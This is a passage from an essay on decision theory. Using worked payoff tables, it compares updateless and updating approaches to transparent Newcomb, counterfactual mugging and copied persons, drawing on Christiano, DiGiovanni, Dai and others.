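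After reading their critics, Piccione and Rubinstein wrote that they were still confused about how to resolve the paradox. Most of the proposals they discuss recommend continuing with probability 2/3, but for different reasons. The economist Itzhak Gilboa, for example, replaces the driver with two agents who are equally likely to reach the first exit. Piccione and Rubinstein object that these agents could do something the driver can't. If one always leaves and the other always continues, they get home whenever the one who continues goes first, so their average payoff is 2. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern lets the driver reconsider only at the first exit, where he would still choose 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein find this hard to justify, since a driver who reconsiders his plan and approves it could just as well be at the second exit.

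## Transparent Newcomb and the counterfactual coin toss

The absent-minded driver already knew in the bar everything he would know at an exit. In transparent Newcomb and counterfactual mugging, the agent learns something between planning and acting that makes the plan look like a waste of money. Christiano and DiGiovanni agree that the later self will want to abandon the plan and that the earlier self has a reason to prevent this, but they disagree about whether the agent's values have changed.

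### Three ways of choosing

Both cases grew out of Newcomb's problem. In a version with Christiano's figures, a small box holds $1,000 and a closed big box holds either $10,000 or nothing. A woman may take the big box alone or take both. A very accurate predictor has already put $10,000 in the big box if he expected her to take it alone, and has left the big box empty otherwise.

A causal decision theorist compares acts by what they would cause, and treats everything her choice can't influence as fixed. The money is either in the big box or not, so she takes both boxes and ends up $1,000 better off than if she had left the small one. An evidential decision theorist compares acts by how well she should expect things to go, given that she performs each one. Leaving the small box is strong evidence that the big one is full, so she leaves it.

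Both judge single acts by what they believe when they choose. Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, notes that standard decision theory requires this focus on the time of decision. Wei Dai invented updateless decision theory, which instead compares policies. A policy assigns an act to each thing the agent might observe. An updateless agent finds the policy with the highest expected utility according to her prior, the probabilities she had before seeing the evidence, and then does what it prescribes for whatever she observes. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) calls agents of the more familiar kind "updateful".

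An updateless agent still learns. She can take an umbrella on wet days and leave it home on dry ones, because that is a good policy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about decision theory and artificial intelligence, says that from this standpoint, learning means reacting to new information the way one's past self would have wanted.

### Two open boxes

In transparent Newcomb, the woman can see into both boxes before she chooses. The predictor has put $10,000 in the big box only if he expects her to leave the small one whatever she sees in the big one. If he is always right, she has four possible policies:

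| Policy | The big box | She gets |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the small box whatever she sees | Full | $10,000 |
| Take it whatever she sees | Empty | $1,000 |
| Take it only if the big box is empty | Empty | $1,000 |
| Take it only if the big box is full | Empty | $0 |

The last row answers the common objection that a spiteful person could always prove the predictor wrong by doing the opposite of what he expected. He correctly predicts that she would take the small box too if she saw that the big one was full, so he leaves the big one empty.

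The updateless agent chooses the first policy. But once the woman has looked, taking the small box gets her an extra $1,000 whether the big box is full or empty. A causal or evidential decision theorist in her position would take it, because she already knows what the big box contains.

Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. A policy of leaving the small box is worth 0.99 × $10,000 = $9,900 on average, and one of taking it is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $11,000 = $1,100. Before looking, the woman would pay up to $8,800 to stop herself from taking the small box. *Newcomb's problem is just a standard time consistency problem* similarly recommends one answer to Newcomb's problem for someone who can commit in advance and the other for someone choosing in the moment. The central bank's best choices in January and December differ in a similar way.

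Christiano points out that an evidential decision theorist could also shut her eyes, so that leaving the small box would still be evidence that the big one was full. Refusing to look doesn't contradict I. J. Good's proof that free evidence is always worth having, because Good's agent doesn't face a predictor who reacts to what she would do with the evidence.

### A coin that has already landed

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) presents a purer case. Omega, a perfectly honest being that can predict anyone's decisions, tells a woman that it has tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks her for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if she would have paid the $100 on tails.

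Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After tails, paying just costs her $100. If she had known about the game beforehand, she could have signed a contract to lose $1,000 to a third party if she refused. But she hears about it only after the coin has landed. Nesov adds that she will never meet Omega again, and that even if there are many parallel worlds, the coin lands tails in nearly all of them. He asks whether giving up $100 for a benefit that exists only in a possibility that didn't happen could ever count as winning.

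A commenter on the post suggests a more ordinary version. A company has two $100 lottery tickets left, one of which will win $10,000. You are out when it calls, so your friend Bob buys one for you with his own money, and it loses. Most people would probably pay Bob back. But as another commenter says, Bob is your friend and Omega isn't. Bob also differs from Omega in that he might have given you the winnings even if you wouldn't have repaid him for a losing ticket. The feeling that you owe Bob $100 is therefore weak evidence that you should pay Omega.

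### Does she stop caring?

Christiano thinks a woman looking at an empty big box is in the same situation as the creature whose goals change at midnight. Before she looked, she cared about all the versions of herself she might turn out to be, in proportion to how likely they were. Once she sees the empty box, she stops caring about the versions who see a full one. Her beliefs have also changed, but Christiano attributes the conflict with her earlier self to the change in what she cares about.

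He illustrates this by supposing that the predictor runs detailed simulations of her. One simulated woman sees a full box and another sees an empty one. The predictor then fills the real woman's box or leaves it empty, depending on their choices. A simulated woman who leaves the small box can only benefit somebody outside the simulation. If she doesn't care about that person, she may as well take the $1,000, since for all she knows she is the real one.

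Someone who wanted the money for charity might choose differently. She could reason that if she is in a simulation, leaving the small box may give $10,000 to a real woman who will spend it just as well. *EDT with updating double counts* makes the related claim that if the world is large and random enough, evidential decision theorists who rule out only worlds in which they don't exist will act updatelessly in cases like transparent Newcomb. Nesov's stipulation about the coin seems designed to exclude such reasons.

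Christiano doesn't think rationality requires anyone to stop caring about other possibilities. He thinks most people are at least drawn towards caring only about this world, but he can imagine a mind that still cares about the world where the coin came up heads. That mind would pay Omega, and its earlier and later selves would not disagree.

### Or does she just know more?

DiGiovanni describes the same conflict without any change in values. He says that a person's earlier and later selves mostly share their values but have different evidence, and that they have no privileged standpoint from which all could agree on what to do. Each should therefore do what is best given its own evidence, as time-slice rationality implies.

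In his version of transparent Newcomb, the big box may contain $1 million. Someone might object that if the later self shares the earlier one's values, she must want the million too. DiGiovanni agrees that she does, but she can't do anything to make it more likely that the money is there, because she can see whether it is. With $1,000 in the small box, both selves rank the outcomes like this:

million and small box > million only > small box only > nothing

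If the big box is full, she chooses between the first two outcomes, and if it is empty, between the last two. In both cases she prefers to take the small box. Binding herself before she looked could have affected which choice she faced. DiGiovanni therefore blames the earlier self's inability to bind her.

An updateless agent could reply that she is choosing a policy rather than a single act, and that the policy of leaving the small box in problems like this makes the most money. DiGiovanni answers that it makes the most money only according to her prior, from before she knew what was in the large box, and that using the prior now that she does know assumes updateless theory is right. His opponents could likewise object that he assumes she should use her present evidence. He says he sees no independent reason to measure success from any standpoint except the agent's own, but someone who thinks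 of herself as a single agent over time may not accept that her own standpoint is the one she has at that moment.

Several of his other replies concern what it takes to bind a later self. He argues that if the earlier self can determine what she will later do, she should, and that time-slice rationality is enough to explain why. But he agrees with Gauthier's critics that an intention alone doesn't bind the later self. He compares it to announcing support for a social norm, which doesn't oblige anyone else to follow it.

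People do get themselves to the gym by deciding to go, and they keep secrets they could safely tell. DiGiovanni thinks these plans work because the later self comes to find the planned act more attractive. Once people are at the gym, going home would feel like a waste of effort, and their conscience makes them want to keep the secret. DiGiovanni can't imagine similarly making himself want to leave behind money he can see, especially if the prize were whatever he ultimately cared about most.

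DiGiovanni also discusses a question from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith about Parfit's hitchhiker. If the man in the desert would gladly fit himself with a bomb that would blow off his arm unless he paid the driver in town, why not skip the bomb and just pay? He compares this to asking why the man's mother, who wants him to live as much as he does, doesn't burn $5 when the frail, harmless driver demands it in town. She shares her son's values, but burning the money wouldn't help him, because he is already safe.

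The comparison is incomplete, because the driver's decision to rescue the man depended on what he would do, not on his mother. We could fix this by supposing that the driver rescued him only because she predicted that his mother would burn the money. Burning it now would still achieve nothing, but someone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay might well think the mother should burn the money too.

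### Why her choices can't settle it

Dai raised a difficulty for DiGiovanni in an online exchange. Suppose someone cares only about the real world and is sure there is only one. Her later self knows more about which world that is, so it seems strange that her earlier self should want to overrule a later self with the same values. Dai would find the conflict easier to understand if the person's values kept shifting to whichever worlds she might still be in. DiGiovanni answered that knowing more gives the later self different incentives, and that it would be confusing to call this a difference in values.

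No choice she makes after the toss can tell us which description is right. Let *P*(*w*) be the prior probability of a world *w*, and *U*(*a*, *w*) the utility of act *a* in that world. On DiGiovanni's reading, when she learns some fact *E* she keeps *U* and updates her probabilities, so she ranks acts by

∑ *P*(*w* | *E*) *U*(*a*, *w*)

In worlds where *E* is false, *P*(*w* | *E*) is 0. In the others, it equals *P*(*w*)/*P*(*E*). The sum is therefore the same as

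(1/*P*(*E*)) × ∑ *P*(*w*) *U*(*a*, *w*), counting only worlds where *E* is true

The factor 1/*P*(*E*) is the same for every act, so leaving it out doesn't change the ranking. The rest of the formula is what she would calculate on Christiano's reading if she kept her prior but her utilities gave no weight to worlds where *E* is false.

In the coin toss, this gives three ways to evaluate paying after tails:

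| How she reasons after tails | Probability of heads | Weight on the heads world | Value of paying | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates her beliefs and keeps her values | 0 | 1 | −$100 | $0 |
| Keeps her prior and stops caring about heads | ½ | 0 | −$50 | $0 |
| Keeps both | ½ | 1 | $4,950 | $0 |

The women in the first two rows make the same choices. For the snack experiments, Strack and Taubinsky recommend asking people to name prices, but that wouldn't distinguish these women, because halving every value leaves the prices unchanged. Offering a contract before the toss wouldn't distinguish them either, because both women expect to refuse and would pay up to $4,950 to bind themselves.

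The proof assumes that *P*(*E*) is the same whichever act she chooses, which is true of a fair coin but may not be true of the boxes. Suppose an evidential decision theorist sees a full box, keeps her prior and gives no weight to worlds where the box is empty. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, leaving the small box scores 0.99 × $10,000 = $9,900 and taking it scores 0.01 × $11,000 = $110, so she leaves it. If she had updated, she would have compared $10,000 with $11,000 and taken the small box.

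The difference arises because giving a world no weight amounts to treating it as worth $0, so she has a reason to make the full box more likely. Lukas Finnveden noticed something similar in a comment on Christiano's argument. If the woman who sees an empty box leaves the $1,000 behind, the woman who sees a full one becomes more likely to exist but is no better off. For the two readings to match in every case, the woman must care about how things go for people who see what she sees, but not about how likely those people are to exist.

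Hanson made the general point in his exchange with Dai that for any pair of beliefs and utilities, many other pairs would produce the same choices. To choose among these pairs, he attributes a change in someone's choices to her beliefs if a change in the world explains it, and to her utilities if a change in her explains it. How the coin landed is a fact about the world, so Hanson's rule favours DiGiovanni's reading. Dai agreed that preferences have an objective and a subjective part, but suspected that the line between them might not fall between beliefs and utilities.

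The same-evidence test also favours DiGiovanni. Before and after the toss, the woman ranks the complete histories in the same order:

heads and $10,000 > no money changes hands > tails and she pays $100

She differs here from the impatient discounter, whose two selves rank dated payments in opposite orders. To find a change in the woman's values, Christiano has to ask how she ranks sets of possible histories rather than single ones, including histories she now knows didn't happen. Before the toss, she prefers the set in which she gets $10,000 on heads and pays $100 on tails. After tails, she cares only about the history in which the coin landed tails.

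Christiano could object that the test is unfair to his reading. In the test, the earlier self learns that the coin will land tails, and on his view learning this makes her stop caring about heads. That is a fair point about what causes her to stop caring. But the objection also implies that no evidence about her choices could count against his description, so we need some other reason to prefer it.

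### The umbrella again

A possible reason is that it explains why the conflict arises. To test this, suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of rain tomorrow. For one person, carrying an umbrella is as bad as losing $1, and getting wet is as bad as losing $10. She plans to take the umbrella only if it rains. In the morning the sky is clear, so she leaves the umbrella at home.

On Christiano's reading, she stopped caring about the version of herself in the rain when she saw the clear sky. The same would be true whenever anyone learned anything, so all learning would involve a change of values. Yet she doesn't disagree with her earlier self about the umbrella. The value of her policy is

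0.3 × (value of what she does in the rain) + 0.7 × (value of what she does under a clear sky)

Her choice under a clear sky affects only the second term, so the choice that is best for the whole plan is also best once she has looked outside.

Now suppose a neighbour who can predict her behaviour will give her $20 on a rainy day if she would have carried the umbrella on a clear one. Carrying it on clear days costs her 0.7 × $1 = $0.70 on average and earns her 0.3 × $20 = $6. The night before, she wants to commit to carrying it, but once she sees a clear sky, carrying it is only a nuisance. She has lost interest in the rainy world just as much as she did in the original case. The new conflict arises because the neighbour has made her payoff in one world depend on what she does in the other.

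Updating her beliefs doesn't produce the conflict by itself either, since she does that in both cases. DiGiovanni's reading also depends on the neighbour, but it doesn't require us to say that someone changes her values whenever she looks out of the window. Christiano's reading has the advantage of drawing attention to an alternative, which is that a woman who still cared about the rainy world would carry the umbrella under a clear sky without being confused about the weather.

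### What the later self may do

On both readings, the woman who refuses Omega makes no mistake about the facts and acts sensibly on what she cares about. Christiano nevertheless says he is tentatively comfortable with updateless decision theory. He no longer finds updating plausible as a basic principle of choice, and he thinks his own concern for others is fairly stable across possibilities, partly because he is unsure whether the world he sees is the real one. But he doesn't think the woman should leave the small box simply because her earlier self would have wanted her to. If she now cares only about herself in this world, she has a good case for taking the box.

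DiGiovanni says that he cares only about the real world and that acting otherwise would mean pretending to have preferences he doesn't have. He rejects updateless theory as a standard of rationality, though he accepts that it might be useful to convince oneself of it in advance. He worries that people will then apply it where this justification fails. For example, some people use updateless reasoning about mathematical facts, as though there had been a time when they didn't know those facts and could have made commitments. Others may expect a mere intention to bring the benefits of a commitment, and give up money without having bound themselves to anything.

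DiGiovanni and Christiano therefore agree about a woman who learns of the game before the toss and can sign a contract. They may disagree about the woman in Nesov's example, who never had that chance. DiGiovanni would keep the $100, while Christiano's answer depends on whether she still cares about what would have happened on heads.

### Trades between possible selves

Binding oneself before the toss seems quite different from the Russian nobleman's attempt to control his older self. Christiano argues that the woman's present values are already a reasonable compromise between the people she may become, because she cares about each of them in proportion to its probability. If someone's preferences were about to turn into one of two sets at random, it would be worth giving something up to turn them into a suitable mixture of both. The woman already has such a mixture, so she should try to keep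 it. The young nobleman, by contrast, was a socialist who gave no weight to what his conservative older self would want.

A symmetrical version of the game shows how all the possible selves might gain from this. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks the woman for $100, then gives her $10,000 if she would also have paid had it landed the other way. Someone who would always pay is certain to gain $9,900, while someone who would always refuse gets nothing.

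Finnveden thinks that possible selves who could all gain like this can often cooperate without keeping their values fixed. Suppose the woman is an evidential decision theorist and sees heads. She has updated and cares only about the world she is in. But her two possible selves think alike, so her paying is evidence that she would have paid on tails. She therefore pays, because she expects to come out $9,900 ahead.

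In Nesov's original game, she has no such reason. The woman who sees tails can benefit only the woman who sees heads, who has nothing to offer in return. According to Finnveden, most of what someone gains by fixing her values comes from transfers like this one, or from changing which of her possible selves are likely to exist. She weighs their interests by her present view, and some of them will predictably lose. He still thinks fixing her values is a good thing to do. A defender of the contract can add that the woman who sees tails loses only $100 and, until the toss, had the same chance of $10,000 as anyone else who signed.

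More control over one's later choices isn't always an advantage, though. Schwarz, in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, describes a two-stage game in which a box contains $100 if a predictor expected the player to "one-box". She chooses to one-box, to "two-box" or to let a coin decide. (The other box is empty, so this choice affects her winnings only through the prediction and the later bet.) Before the box is opened, she must bet on whether the prediction was right. The predictor can foresee her choice but not the coin, and the bets pay as follows:

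| Her bet | If she is right | If she is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction was right | Wins $25 | Loses $75 |
| The prediction was wrong | Wins $75 | Loses $25 |

On one version of causal decision theory, a player who makes the two choices separately will one-box, bet that the prediction was right and get $125. If she could choose both moves at once, she couldn't settle on that plan. Expecting the box to be full, she would do better to two-box and bet that the prediction was wrong, which would bring $175. But the predictor would foresee this too, and she would then want to change her plan again. The only plan she can stick to is to toss the coin and bet that the prediction was wrong, which is worth $75 on average. Her desires stay the same and she learns nothing about the outside world between the stages, yet she should decline a chance to bind herself, because the predictor leaves her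 worse options if she can.

### Is the conflict always a defect?

Yudkowsky disagrees with both Christiano and DiGiovanni. He holds that this kind of inconsistency is always wrong, because an agent with it would want to change itself if it reflected on how it makes decisions. Hanson had called such cases simple examples of time inconsistency, like wanting to commit to punishing anyone who harms you and then finding, once someone has, that punishing them isn't worth the effort. Yudkowsky replied that an agent able to modify itself would make sure it still wanted to punish them.

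This concern about self-modification helped motivate updateless decision theory. According to LessWrong's entry on the theory, an AI system with inconsistent preferences would have an incentive to modify itself, which is risky, and an advanced system may also need to reason about successors it builds.

Yudkowsky also argues that a decision that is rational given some information and a utility function can't stop being rational at a later date, any more than 2 + 2 can equal 4 in Dallas and 3 in Minneapolis. He assumes that the agent has learned nothing relevant in the meantime and that its values don't refer to itself at a particular time. But the woman in Nesov's game has learned that the coin landed tails. On DiGiovanni's reading her information has changed, and on Christiano's her utility function has, so Yudkowsky's argument doesn't show that either of her selves is mistaken.

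The argument from self-modification is stronger, but it doesn't support full updateless theory. Yudkowsky worked out what a causal decision theorist would become if it could rewrite itself on a given day. It would cooperate with predictors whose predictions depended on contact with it after that day, but still treat earlier predictions as fixed. In his view, this just lets one of its selves win out over the others, which is a reason to start from a different theory. DiGiovanni could take the same result as support for his own view, since the agent would only be binding its later selves from the first day it could.

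In a discussion under *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, one participant similarly says that someone who makes herself updateless should use the prior she has at the time of the change, and may keep relying on what she learned before then. Under that rule, Nesov's woman would not be persuaded to pay, because she learns about the game and that the coin landed tails at the same moment.

Philosophers may be more willing than Yudkowsky to leave the conflict unresolved. Schwarz reports in *Dynamic rationality* that most of them, like Hedden, don't seem to believe in rules of rationality that connect a person's attitudes at different times.

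Even someone who accepts updateless theory has to decide which possibilities belong in her prior. A commenter on Nesov's post imagines a second being that gives $10,000 to people who would refuse Omega. If *p* is the chance of meeting this being instead of Omega, a policy of paying is worth (1 − *p*) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth *p* × $10,000, so paying is better only if *p* is below about one third. She might dismiss the second being because Omega is the one that turned up, but she learned that after forming her prior, just as she learned that the coin landed tails. If she may use the first fact, she needs a reason why she may not also use the second. An updateless agent can give one only by going back to the prior, where a policy of paying Omega looks good if beings like Omega are sufficiently more likely than beings that reward refusal.

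## Copies of one person and concern for oneself

The woman who sees tails in Omega's game can ignore the woman who would have seen heads, because the other woman doesn't exist. Christiano describes a series of thought experiments about himself in which this explanation gradually stops applying.

At 7:00, Christiano thinks there is a 50% chance that a bell will ring at 8:00. If he has to stub his toe in only one of the two possible worlds, he doesn't mind which. By 8:01 he has heard the bell, and he would much rather the Christiano in the world where it didn't ring had the sore toe. It seems natural to say that he always cared about what happens to him and has now learned a fact. DiGiovanni describes the coin toss this way, and none of Christiano's choices could show that the description is wrong.

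Now suppose a machine duplicates him at 7:00 and sends the copies to two cities, only one of which has the bell. Until 8:00 neither copy knows which city he is in, and each cares equally about both copies. When one of them hears the bell, he starts to favour the copy in the city with the bell. He can't say he has learned which outcome is real, because both are, and he already knew that one copy would hear a bell. He has learned only which copy he is, much as the absent-minded driver might learn which exit he has reached. So he has to reply instead that he cared about himself all along but didn't know which copy he was.

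This reply fails if we ask Christiano what he wants before the copying. There is only one of him then, so he can't wonder which copy he is. He knows that both copies will exist and cares about both. At some point between then and the bell, he becomes much more parochial.

One remaining reply is that he cared only about what would happen to him, and before the copying he was unsure which copy he would become. Christiano finds this very unpersuasive because he sees no reason to think there is a fact about which copy "I" refers to. But he also thinks the dispute is semantic by this stage. Either the preferences change, or they stay the same but refer to something like "the real me", and the meaning of that phrase changes.

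The same-evidence test counts this as a change of values. Before the copying, he would be indifferent between two fully described histories, one in which the man in the bell city stubs his toe and one in which the man in the silent city does. After hearing the bell, he is no longer indifferent. He couldn't have learned "I am in the bell city" before the copying, because he wasn't in either city then. Christiano's ranking depends on which man is "I", much as the discounter's depends on which day is "now".

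In an example from Wei Dai, one of the copies can choose between 1 unit of pleasure for himself and 2 units for the other copy. A selfish copy will take the 1 unit even if he gets the offer straight after the copying, before he knows which city he is in. So his values have already changed by then, and he learns from the bell only which city's resident to favour.

### What the remaining reply requires

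Christiano could keep the fixed-values reading only if he believed that a full description of both copies, including their bodies and memories, leaves out which of them will be him. He would also have to assign a probability to each copy being him, and care about each copy only because it might be him. All this would make sense if he had a soul that travelled to just one of the cities.

But then, if a reliable angel told him before the copying that he was going to the bell city, he should immediately lose his special concern for the man in the silent one. If he would still care about both, he doesn't have the values this reading attributes to him. The odds are also doubtful. One writer on cloning puzzles argues that nobody can assign probabilities to which copy will be "the real me" without making up some assumptions.

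Some philosophers have defended the less mysterious view that two men were there all along, sharing one body until the copying. Each could then have been selfish from the start without knowing which of the two he was. The drawback is that the number of men in the room at 6:59 depends on whether the machine works at 7:00.

### Is the dispute only about words?

Before the copying, a selfish man would want the copy who gets Dai's offer to give the other copy 2 units. Dai points out that the man would therefore want to turn himself into some other kind of agent first. Both descriptions of his values support this, but they can differ over how much he gains from the change. If he cares fully about each copy, he gains 2 − 1 = 1 unit. If he thinks he has an even chance of becoming either copy, he gains only ½ × 2 − ½ × 1 = 0.5. So a man who would give up 0.8 units of present pleasure for the change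 must care about the copies as more than two ways his own life might go. A man who would give up only 0.5 might hold either view, since someone who expects to continue as both copies could still give each of them half weight.

The descriptions also have different implications for regret. Suppose he knows that one copy will wake up on a beach and the other in a cold street. If there was a fact about which copy he would become, the man in the street took a gamble and lost. If there wasn't, nobody lost a gamble, because exactly what he expected has happened. The man in the street can still envy the other copy, but it is hard to see how he has been unlucky.

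What the copies can say to each other also depends on why the earlier man cared about them. If he cared about each copy only as someone he might become, a copy who now knows which one he is can regard the other as a stranger with the same past. But if he cared about both for their own sake, the other copy can appeal to the wishes of someone they both remember being. The copy making the choice may still ask why those wishes should bind him, as the nobleman might at 60.

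Christiano's claim that the dispute is semantic is therefore mostly right about what a copy will do. It is less convincing about how much the earlier man should give up to prevent this, or about what the copies may later feel and ask of each other.

### The altruist who is copied

Christiano then replaces sore toes with dollars and supposes that he would spend any extra money on making the world better. After hearing the bell, he would still pay $1 so that his counterpart in the other city could have $2, because his counterpart would spend the money just as well. He would have wanted the same before the copying, so his earlier and later selves agree. The machine and the bell are the same as in the selfish case, and he learns just as much about where he is. The conflict between the two cities therefore comes from an indexical preference, his wish that things go well for "me", and not from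 copying or evidence alone.

In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz discusses when a person's separate choices should add up to the best plan. One might expect them to if her basic "uncentred" desires don't change. These are her preferences between worlds described without saying which person in them she is, or what time it is for her. The altruist's uncentred desires stay the same throughout, but the selfish man's change. (Schwarz thinks that even this condition isn't always enough, and his two-stage game with the predictor and the bet is a counterexample.)

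Armstrong (2011) makes a related point in a paper on what he calls anthropic decision theory, which deals with agents who are unsure which of several people they are. He finds that their decisions depend on whether they are selfish or altruistic towards one another. A simple case with invented details shows how attitudes to copies can matter. A woman will wake up as one person if a fair coin lands heads and as two if it lands tails. Nobody who wakes knows how it landed, and each can buy a ticket that pays $1 on tails. All of them will decide alike. At a price of *x* dollars, the expected gain is

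- ½ × 2(1 − *x*) − ½*x* = 1 − 1.5*x*, if they care about their total winnings;
- ½(1 − *x*) − ½*x* = 0.5 − *x*, if they care about their average winnings.

So they should buy at any price below about 67 cents in the first case but only below 50 cents in the second, even though they have the same evidence in both. Armstrong claims only that agents who follow his theory can make certain gains, not that it is the ideal way to make decisions.

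Altruism doesn't remove every conflict. When there is just one city and the bell either rings or doesn't, an altruist who has heard it may or may not still care about the people in the silent world, as with the coin toss. Christiano says many people's intuitions about this depend on why the bell rang. If it rang by chance, they can imagine distant worlds where a similar person heard nothing. If it rang because some remote digit of pi is even, no such world exists, and they just didn't know the digit. An altruist who cares only about real people will still refuse to pay Omega after tails, and her earlier self will still wish she would pay.

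### Where selfish values come from

Dai takes up the origin of this kind of preference in *Where do selfish values come from?* He asks how a mind could come to care about itself in particular, and considers three designs from the theory of artificial intelligence:

- it could care about what it perceives, such as its own pleasure;
- it could have fixed preferences about the world that include a detailed description of the individual it favours;
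- it could begin by caring about everyone and, with each observation, stop caring about anyone who hasn't observed the same thing.

Dai doesn't think people start out with fixed preferences of this sort, because nobody is born with a detailed description of himself in his brain. The mind that narrows its concern as it learns closely matches how Christiano describes himself, since it stops caring about the man in the silent city when the bell rings. But Dai notes that this mind and one that cared only about its own perceptions would both refuse to pay Omega, so both would have a reason to change themselves beforehand.

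A commenter on Dai's post suggests that a brain can favour the person it belongs to by pointing at him, without a description of who he is. A computer can store a number that gives the position of some data on its disk, and the same number will pick out different data on another computer. Similarly, the two copies could have exactly the same preference in their heads, and each would want the pleasure for himself.

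This may be why selfishness seems so constant in ordinary life. For someone who has never been copied, "me" refers to the same person at breakfast and at dinner, so her selfish preferences at the two times rarely conflict over who should benefit.

### Freezing or rewinding

Dai asks what people should do about selfish values if they can change them. A mind whose concern has been narrowing would, by its present standards, want to freeze its values so that they couldn't narrow further. A person might instead decide that the narrowing was a mistake from the beginning and try to rewind her values to an earlier state. If she rewound them to before her first observation, she would no longer be selfish at all. Or she might leave everything as it is, perhaps because she doesn't want to make decisions in a way that feels too alien. Dai doesn't choose between these options, and suspects that selfishness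 raises as many hard philosophical problems as altruism.

He later asked Christiano whether the man about to be copied would, and should, alter his brain to keep caring about both copies if he could. Christiano answered that, if possible, he would want to resolve to keep caring about his copies even after learning which one he was. He didn't particularly want to undo past changes, so he favours freezing his values over rewinding them. He also thought it unclear whether someone should modify himself to prevent changes in his values unless doing so had very little downside, because his decisions may be related in complicated ways to those of his past and future copies.

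Christiano expects familiar arguments from decision theory and morality to make copies quite generous to each other, even if the copied person's brain isn't changed. If both copies get Dai's offer and think alike, they can cooperate, as the possible selves do in the symmetrical version of Omega's game, and get 2 units each instead of 1. If only one copy gets the offer, this argument gives him no reason to be generous.

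Freezing one's values raises the problem of which date to choose. In his exchange with DiGiovanni, Dai imagined someone who plans to become updateless according to the prior he has today. That person might reflect that at 15 he would have chosen the prior he had then, if he had known about updatelessness. He could treat not having done so as an accident and act as though he had. DiGiovanni replied that from his present standpoint he saw no mistake to correct. Someone who freezes his values before the copying could give a similar answer if asked why he doesn't choose an earlier date. Another participant asked whether anyone would want their ten-year-old self to have had the power to fix their outlook permanently.

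There are also reasons not to freeze. Dai suggested that an agent might value being selfish, or value the existence of selfish agents. One reader of the discussion thought that a selfish person might be generous enough to his later selves to let each follow his own interests. But a participant in a later debate argued that it always makes sense to commit to caring about one's copies, and that anyone who doesn't is irrational, much like a steep discounter who can't agree with his later self. If that is right, a man who could have bound himself before the copying and didn't was irrational, but it doesn't follow that a copy who takes the 1 unit has made a mistake.

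### Selfishness as inconstancy

Some people have tried to treat selfishness as a special kind of value with its own rules for copies. One proposal is that a person should in effect average over her copies, so that she and they agree about how much a treat is worth. If each copy will get one sweet, each will count it as one sweet, so she should also count it as one sweet before she is copied, however many copies there are.

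One objection to this rule uses the case of someone whose spaceship is about to be destroyed and who can copy himself to any of ten other ships. Their chances of survival are independent and run from 10 per cent, 9 per cent and so on down to 1 per cent. If he copies himself to all of them, the chance that at least one copy survives is about 43 per cent. But the average copy's chance is only 5.5 per cent, so under the rule he should copy himself only to the safest ship, which has a 10 per cent chance.

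A reader of Christiano's argument recalled this approach, but saw some sense in treating selfishness as values that change over time instead. On that view, a selfish person has an ordinary ranking of complete histories at each moment, and the ranking changes predictably. The view needs no special rule to make her agree with her copies. Before she is copied, she can care about them as much or as little as she likes and decide whether to bind them.

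This puts her in the nobleman's position, except that before the copying she may care equally about everyone she would bind, as the woman in Omega's game does before the toss.
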